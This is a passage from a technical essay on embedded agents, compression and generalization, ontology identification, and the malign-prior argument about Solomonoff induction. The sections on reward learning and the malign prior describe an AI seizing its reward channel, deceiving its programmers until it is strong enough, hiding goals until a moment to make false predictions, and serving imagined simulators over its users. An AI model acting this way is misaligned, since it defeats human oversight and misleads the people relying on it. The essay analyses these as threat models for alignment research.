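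Natural data sets also differ in how much structure they contain. With models of up to 160 million parameters, a collection of web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels. These figures are estimates for neural networks, not for all programs within the time limit. A quick estimate, which adds up how much the loss at each training step exceeded the final loss, is typically several times larger than a more rigorous one, but both generally rank data sets in the same order. The proofs show only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, so the evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments. High epiplexity doesn't mean that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

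### An agent made of cells

Epiplexity limits the observer's time but doesn't specify where the observer is. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) places the agent inside the computation that runs its world. Its worlds are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation, and local, meaning every cell follows the same rule and responds only to a finite neighbourhood. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

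An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells. Some receive inputs, some hold outputs, and the rest store its internal state. The world's rule updates them all, so the agent's learning is part of the world's computation. Outside influences reach the internal cells only through the cells around them. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if those surrounding cells are exactly the agent's inputs, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that exchanges actions and observations with a partially observable environment. The dualistic picture is therefore correct for some embedded agents in this framework, but it is not assumed for all of them.

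The agent's 20 internal cells have only about a million possible states, so if its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within about a million steps. The further ahead the agent looks, the more of the world matters to it. In the Game of Life, the colour of one cell ten steps from now can depend on 441 cells, and its colour a hundred steps from now can depend on more than 40,000. However large the agent is, looking far enough ahead involves more cells than it has.

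Lewandowski and colleagues measure description length with the world itself as the reference machine. This is less arbitrary than letting a theorist pick a programming language, although someone still has to decide how to lay out a program and its output on the grid. The agent does not know the world's rule at the start, so it cannot measure lengths this way or use them as a prior.

They use this measure to define *interactivity*. Let $b$ be the record of the agent's inputs and outputs, and let the future be the next $T$ steps:

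$$I_T = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

If describing an agent's future behaviour takes 600 bits from scratch but 100 bits given its past, its interactivity is 500 bits. An agent that repeats one action forever or acts at random scores close to zero. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, but they call this thesis speculative.

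They argue that an agent's highest possible interactivity is at most its capacity plus a constant, and at least some fraction of its capacity minus a constant. The upper limit relies on the claim that behaviour cannot be more complex than the machine that generates it. That claim is reasonable for an agent's outputs, but the record also includes its inputs. An agent watching a random million-bit recording on a loop would have an interactivity of about a million bits, however small its capacity and even if it never adapted to anything. The upper limit is safer for an agent that perceives only its own actions.

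The experiment used an agent smaller than its world. Because Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, cannot be computed, the researchers used prediction errors instead. A predictor forecast the agent's future actions, and the agent's score was the error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that kept learning. To score well, the agent had to behave in ways that were new but learnable. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero, because the two copies are then identical. This supports the claim that an agent smaller than its world should never stop learning, but only because the score rewards learning by definition.

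Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, the agent planned ten steps ahead, and the network choosing the actions had at most four layers. Linear networks, which only multiply and add, kept their scores up. Their actions formed slowly changing waves that the predictor could follow. Networks that also set negative values to zero between layers, as most practical networks do in some form, collapsed into producing actions with no predictable pattern. Adding layers to the linear networks helped a lot, and widening them helped slightly.

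These results are weak evidence about capacity in the theorem's sense. Extra layers do not let a linear network compute anything that a single layer could not, so depth probably helped by letting the network change faster. Lewandowski and colleagues also point out that ten steps of planning through four layers means training through an effective depth of 40, which may have made the nonlinear networks unstable. Those networks may therefore have failed because of the training method.

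### When short codes predict good performance

An agent that cannot find the shortest program can still ask whether a short description of its past is a sign that it will predict well. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* partly answers this question for neural networks. Yang and colleagues measure a network's complexity by the regret of its prequential code, which is the number of extra bits the code uses while the network is still learning. They prove that the average regret is at least as large as the average description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights gives short descriptions to weights that the same training procedure would often produce from the same inputs with other plausible labels, so even a network with millions of weights can have a short description.

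The theorem requires a condition that can fail either because the network fits its training labels poorly or because it memorises them so thoroughly that they can almost be recovered from its weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a realistic network.

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about test performance when a fixed set of examples is split at random into training and test sets. For training procedures without randomness, this guarantee is empty because it never rules out the possibility that every test answer is wrong. The proof has to account for the length of a description of the split. With four training examples and two test examples, there are 15 possible splits. If a rule is wrong about exactly two of the six examples, there is a 1 in 15 chance that both end up in the test set. Describing the split weakens the guarantee by the same factor of 15, so it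 cannot exclude this case. The same arithmetic applies to sets of any size.

The regret correlates closely with the gap between training and test performance, which is stronger evidence. A rival measure, which estimates how much information the weights retain about the training data, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the gap in error rates across 540 networks trained on one image collection. On a second collection, three of 99 networks had negative regret, but a description length cannot be negative. All three had learned little, getting fewer than a quarter of their training examples right.

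Part of this success comes from how the regret is calculated. The data arrived in 40 blocks, and the code scored each block before the network trained on it, so the regret includes the network's results on examples it had not seen. The correlation supports prequential coding as a practical measure, but it is weaker evidence that weights with short descriptions cause good performance.

The standard guarantee for short rules does give useful numbers. If a rule $f$ of $|f|$ bits fits $n$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

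$$\frac{|f| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 99% confidence, a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples will be wrong at most 0.7% of the time. This also applies to a bounded agent, which only has to find a short rule that fits, not the shortest one.

The guarantee no longer holds if the source changes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones. If the answer to one inner step always matched the final answer in training, a model that could see all its earlier working might learn to copy that answer. Copying is a shorter rule than solving the problem, so a preference for brevity selects it even when the model could also represent the correct method. Such models failed on problems with only slightly longer working than those in training, while models that saw only the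 current step remained accurate.

The shortest rule that fits past observations is especially likely to fail for an embedded agent, because the agent's own actions change what it perceives next. If a robot has always worked in a lit room, its shortest accurate rule for finding the door may be "the door is where the bright patch is", which will fail as soon as the robot switches off the light.

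## Goals and hostile hypotheses in AI design

An agent could predict its percepts almost perfectly and still do nothing its designers want. They want it to change something in the world, such as the amount of diamond or the health of a patient. But an agent that chooses its world-model for brevity may choose one that contains nothing corresponding to diamond or a patient.

### Diamonds in a world without carbon atoms

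Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a deliberately simple goal, making as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification*, an article on the same problem, measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition is precise and avoids any dispute about what people value.

An ontology is the set of things a model treats as real. If an agent's ontology consists of atoms with positions and bonds, a programmer can write a loop that goes through the atoms and counts the right ones. But a Solomonoff-style agent's model is whichever short program reproduces its percepts. That program can store the state of the world in any form, with no labels showing which bits represent a carbon atom. If the best model is a program for quantum physics, which has no atoms among its basic objects, the loop has nothing to count. Every plan then scores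 zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

*Ontology identification* describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose hypotheses are all simulations of classical physics, as physicists understood it around 1900. None of them directly represents our universe, but a classical world can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. One hypothesis that fits the agent's percepts is therefore a classical world in which a giant computer simulates our physics and sends the results to the agent's sensors. Under that hypothesis, the goal refers to carbon atoms in the computer's hardware and surroundings, not to anything we would call a diamond.

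Designers could allow only models that include a labelled list of atoms, but then the agent's prior would lack a grain of truth.

### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the model that defines its goal. De Blanc's solution is a map $\phi$ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by that distribution.

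The map should depend only on how the two models behave, not on how anyone labels their states. De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. Let $T^x$ contain the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and let $A$ contain the probabilities of each percept in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. With a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones, the method minimises

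$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes using the wrong probabilities. The first sum is small if we can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The second term compares the two models' percepts, and the other two terms repeat these comparisons in the opposite direction.

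In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A program searched for good maps from random starting points, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Value |
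|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right-hand end, as expected. This case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Suppose instead that a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, with equal probability, and that nobody will ever open it. Both models might represent the two possibilities, but a map that swaps the diamond and the glass would score as well as the correct one, because the swap changes no prediction. The method preserves distinctions that affect the agent's predictions, but a goal can also depend on other distinctions.

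De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intractable for large models. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids this kind of translation by defining goals in terms of which programs the universe runs and what they output, whatever the physics. That might suit a goal about people's experiences, if experiences correspond to programs, but not a goal about diamonds, which are not programs.

### Learning the sensor instead of the goal

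AIXI's goal refers only to rewards, which are percepts, so the goal stays the same whenever the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy for them. An agent that gains control of its reward signal can give itself the maximum reward forever, and *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* points out that this is correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

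Designers might try to have the agent learn what the rewards are about. Suppose a camera counts the diamonds on a table and sends the number as the reward. In 1,000 trials, it mistakes glass for diamond three times. The agent looks for the shortest rule that accounts for these rewards.

The rule "the reward is the number of diamonds on the table" might take 300 bits to define "diamond" in terms of the agent's world-model, plus about 27 bits to identify the three trials where the camera made a mistake and the rule fails. The rule "the reward is the number the camera sends" has no exceptions and might take 40 bits, because the agent's model already has to represent the camera to predict the agent's percepts. The agent therefore favours the camera rule by 287 bits, and every further camera mistake increases the difference. If the camera had made no mistakes, the difference would still be 260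 bits.

In some trials, the designers could hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera and enter a reward of zero by hand. These trials would refute the rule about the camera, but "the reward is the number that finally reaches the agent" would still fit them. Any correction has to reach the agent through some channel, so there is always a rule about the channel that fits perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein add that punishing an agent for trying to seize the channel would only encourage it to deceive its programmers until it was powerful enough to succeed.

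### Goals as predictions about oneself

A recent proposal uses an embedded agent's self-model to define its goals as events that the agent considers likely only because it expects to bring them about. If a robot is 95% sure that the room will be lit tonight, but would be only 5% sure if it expected to do nothing, then a lit room is one of its goals. An eclipse that it predicts for next week is not a goal, because the prediction doesn't depend on what the robot expects to do.

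This expresses the goal and the world-model in the same terms, so the agent has no separate list of goals to translate when it changes models. But nothing ensures that its goals stay the same. A machine that makes diamonds could adopt a better theory of physics along with a self-model in which it makes graphite.

The definition also seems both too broad and too narrow. The robot expects its wheels to wear down, and they would not if it stood still, but wearing them down is not its goal. A scientist may spend years looking for a cure while believing the chance of success is only 1%, and finding the cure is surely still a goal. The definition needs a further condition, perhaps about how the agent would change its behaviour if the event became harder to achieve.

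### The malign prior argument

An agent with the right goal still needs accurate predictions to achieve it. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior is malign, meaning that some of its influential hypotheses contain intelligent beings who would mislead whoever uses the prior. Xu (2020) gives a longer version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of prediction task that could be at risk. To learn what someone would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, people give a predictor the data they have and ask it for the next bits.

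Many programs print the data observed so far. One, which we can call the honest hypothesis, simulates our universe and reads off the sensor. Another simulates a different universe, in which a civilisation simulates ours and copies the sensor's readings to the place where the program reads its output. The two programs agree until the important prediction, when the civilisation can send something else.

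Xu argues that such a roundabout program can still be short, using an invented version of Python that ignores any letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Written directly, a program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters. The command `exec` runs whatever is inside quotation marks as ordinary Python, and a program that uses it takes 66. The detour through `exec` adds 44 characters to the ordinary 22-character program, and it would add the same 44 to a program of any length. A detour through another universe likewise adds a fixed amount to a program's length.

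A civilisation could discover that its physics is simple and conclude that its universe has substantial weight in the prior. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control what that program predicts by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, but a civilisation could look for places in its universe that are easier to specify and send its messages there.

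According to Xu, a program that predicts correctly and then makes hostile predictions need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. The program specifies only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the inhabitants decide what to do, so it needs no instruction to switch. The regret bound does not prevent such a switch either, because it limits only the total loss, and one false prediction at the wrong moment may add only a few bits.

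### Counting the bits

Let $H$ be the length of the honest hypothesis, and let $C$ be the bits needed for the other universe, its output channel and its inhabitants' decision to interfere. The inhabitants do not know which record we will use, so they have to divide their efforts among many targets. They can ignore all records except those of someone about to make an important decision with this prior. If a random program prints such a record with probability $2^{-s}$, our record's share of their effort is $2^{-H}/2^{-s} = 2^{-(H-s)}$. The length of the hostile hypothesis is therefore about

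$$C + H - s$$

The hostile hypothesis has more weight than the honest one if $s$ is greater than $C$. The complexity of our physics favors neither hypothesis, because the inhabitants have to pick out our universe too.

Xu estimates $C$ using Conway's Game of Life. The rules take about 4 bytes in a suitable language, a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid takes 8, and an instruction to read one cell at long intervals takes 2. The total rounds up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. Nobody knows whether a pattern this small can lead to intelligent life.

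Xu also guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits the inhabitants, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, that saves another 10. A total saving of 30 to 40 bits is well below 128. With made-up figures of 2,000 bits for our physics and 300 for locating the sensor, the comparison looks like this:

| Part of the description | Honest | Hostile, saving 35 bits | Hostile, saving 200 bits |
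|---|---|---|---|
| Other universe | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| Our physics | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Locating the sensor | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Saving from choice of targets | 0 | −35 | −200 |
| Total | 2,300 | 2,393 | 2,228 |

The result therefore depends on whether the inhabitants can save another hundred bits or so. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains where these could come from. Under Solomonoff's prior, a record need not belong to an agent. It could equally come from the inside of a star, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a sensor on a robot. The inhabitants save many of these bits because they only target decision-makers. Hutter's estimate of 111 bits for locating a person left out the code that identifies a person's percepts. If that code is longer than about 100 bits, and most of it distinguishes an agent's percepts from other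 physical signals, the hostile hypothesis could be shorter than the honest one.

Xu argues that the margin is much larger, because observations that reveal an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, compared with 10 to 1,000 for the other universe. But a million bytes of observations can have a much shorter description, so this figure is weak evidence about $s$.

Wyeth quotes a different calculation by Wei Dai, in which a civilisation in a universe with our physics runs a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet. If each is as easy to locate as the original, together they have a trillion times its weight, an advantage of 40 bits. By Kraft's inequality, this is possible only if locating the original takes at least 40 bits. Hutter's count meets this condition, with 78 bits for the star and planet alone. The civilisation could also make a fresh copy to replace each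 reconstruction it had tampered with, so the advantage need not shrink as we make more observations.

### What the inhabitants would have to know

The inhabitants could influence Solomonoff's prior, but they live in a computable universe, where no computer can run it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) asks how they could work out what the prior's users will do. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but practical substitutes favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it answers is extremely slow, so the inhabitants could not influence the substitute's predictions. If they tried to simulate a user whose predictor runs their own universe, the simulation would lag behind them, and the moment to interfere might already have passed.

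A reader replied that influence does not require a full simulation, since one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without simulating it. nostalgebraist answered that small errors can matter a lot in a system that refers to itself, just as leaving out the thin layer of slow air around a wing gives the wrong forces on the whole wing.

The reply shows that rough knowledge can give the inhabitants some influence, but they also have to match our record. If their imperfect simulation loses 0.001 bits more per percept than the honest hypothesis, it will be 100 bits behind after 100,000 percepts. Only a very accurate simulation could keep up, and Xu accepts that running one might take more resources than the influence is worth.

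The inhabitants also cannot observe which part of their universe the program uses for its output. Christiano answers that they could send the same message through many channels, and that the builders of an ordinary camera don't consider the output rule. This seems right, since a conspicuous signal should be easier to specify than a camera on one of many planets.

If just one civilisation in a thousand wanted to interfere, this would add only 10 bits to $C$. Civilisations with opposing aims might cancel one another out, but Xu suggests that a hundred of them could hold a kind of lottery in which each has a 1% chance of interfering, which would add about 7 bits for each. Wyeth suspects, however, that caring about influence over other mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake. If almost every advanced civilisation recognised it as one, this could add far more than 10 bits.

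Wyeth adds that life would have to evolve early, because late dates can take many bits to specify, and that the civilisation would need enormous computers. Interventions would also have to come at moments with short descriptions. Such moments become rarer over time, so an agent that keeps seeing no interference should eventually conclude that there will be none, though this could take many years. Wyeth, who once rejected the argument, now considers it logically possible but guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

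### Faster programs and trained networks

A prior that penalises running time, such as the speed prior, gives lower probability to universes whose inhabitants take a long time to evolve. If a civilisation takes $2^{200}$ steps to appear, a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time adds 200 bits. But the honest hypothesis also simulates a universe, so it receives a similar penalty. The best program under such a prior would probably be some efficient method of prediction rather than either hypothesis.

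That method might have goals. Xu cites an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can still contain a search for another program, and that the program it finds need not be fast or honest. In 2025, a reader of Wyeth's post proposed a mixture over all programs below a fixed length and running time, which keeps the regret bound. Another reader replied that the time limit would exclude our universe. The same reader added that the winning program might be a learning algorithm with goals, which could wait for a good moment to make a false prediction.

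Xu also suggests letting precise historical data determine the reference machine. If the inhabitants could not predict the choice, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by targeting particular machines, but they would keep any savings from targeting decision-makers.

In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior. It requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's percepts, and enough intelligence to reason about which civilisations would run simulations. A powerful neural network could meet all three conditions without simulating another universe, since it could reason about such universes in general terms, as people do.

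Kosoy imagines a being that wakes up without memories among wizards who ask it to save their world. The world's laws are simple and give no sign of a simulation. But the being wants to explain why it is this being and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea, and simulators interested in its decisions would explain that. It then starts to serve them.

One reader doubted that any such argument could persuade a person to harm their family, because people are motivated more by what is in front of them than by abstract theories. Kosoy replied that people have done terrible things because they believed a god would reward them. Kosoy also thought that an AI that paused whenever its hypotheses disagreed would be unsafe, because it would have to ignore very improbable hypotheses to get anything done, and it might consider the honest hypothesis one of them.

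The extension to neural networks is much less certain than the original argument. Solomonoff's mixture contains every program from the start, whereas a hostile predictor in a network would have to develop during training. Nobody has calculated how strongly training favours or disfavours one, and Kosoy leaves the formal analysis to future work.

Kosoy expects that any robust defence must give up the dualistic picture. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the honest hypothesis needs no separate description of where the percepts are. This should remove much of the saving $s$, but the defence works only if the remaining saving is smaller than $C$.

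### Weighing what is at stake

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, presents a version of the malign-prior argument that does not use Solomonoff's prior. People ask an AI whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight a group of aliens or give in to the aliens' demands. The AI decides that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute, run by a civilisation that sympathises with the aliens and wants to influence AIs like it. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

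Matolcsi thinks the people asked the wrong question, because they should care about probabilities weighted by how much the decision matters, and it matters far more in a real universe than in a small simulation. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times as much if it is not. The possibility that it is in the real universe then gets about a thousand times as much weight, so the AI should recommend whatever is best there.

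This works if the AI already knows what matters. An AI that is still learning its goals from people could come to believe that those people are imitations and that their instructions express what the simulators want. That hypothesis fits all the instructions it has received. Designers could tell the AI to ignore simulations while it learns, but they would first have to define a simulation precisely enough for the AI to recognise one inside an arbitrary program. This looks at least as hard as finding the carbon atoms.
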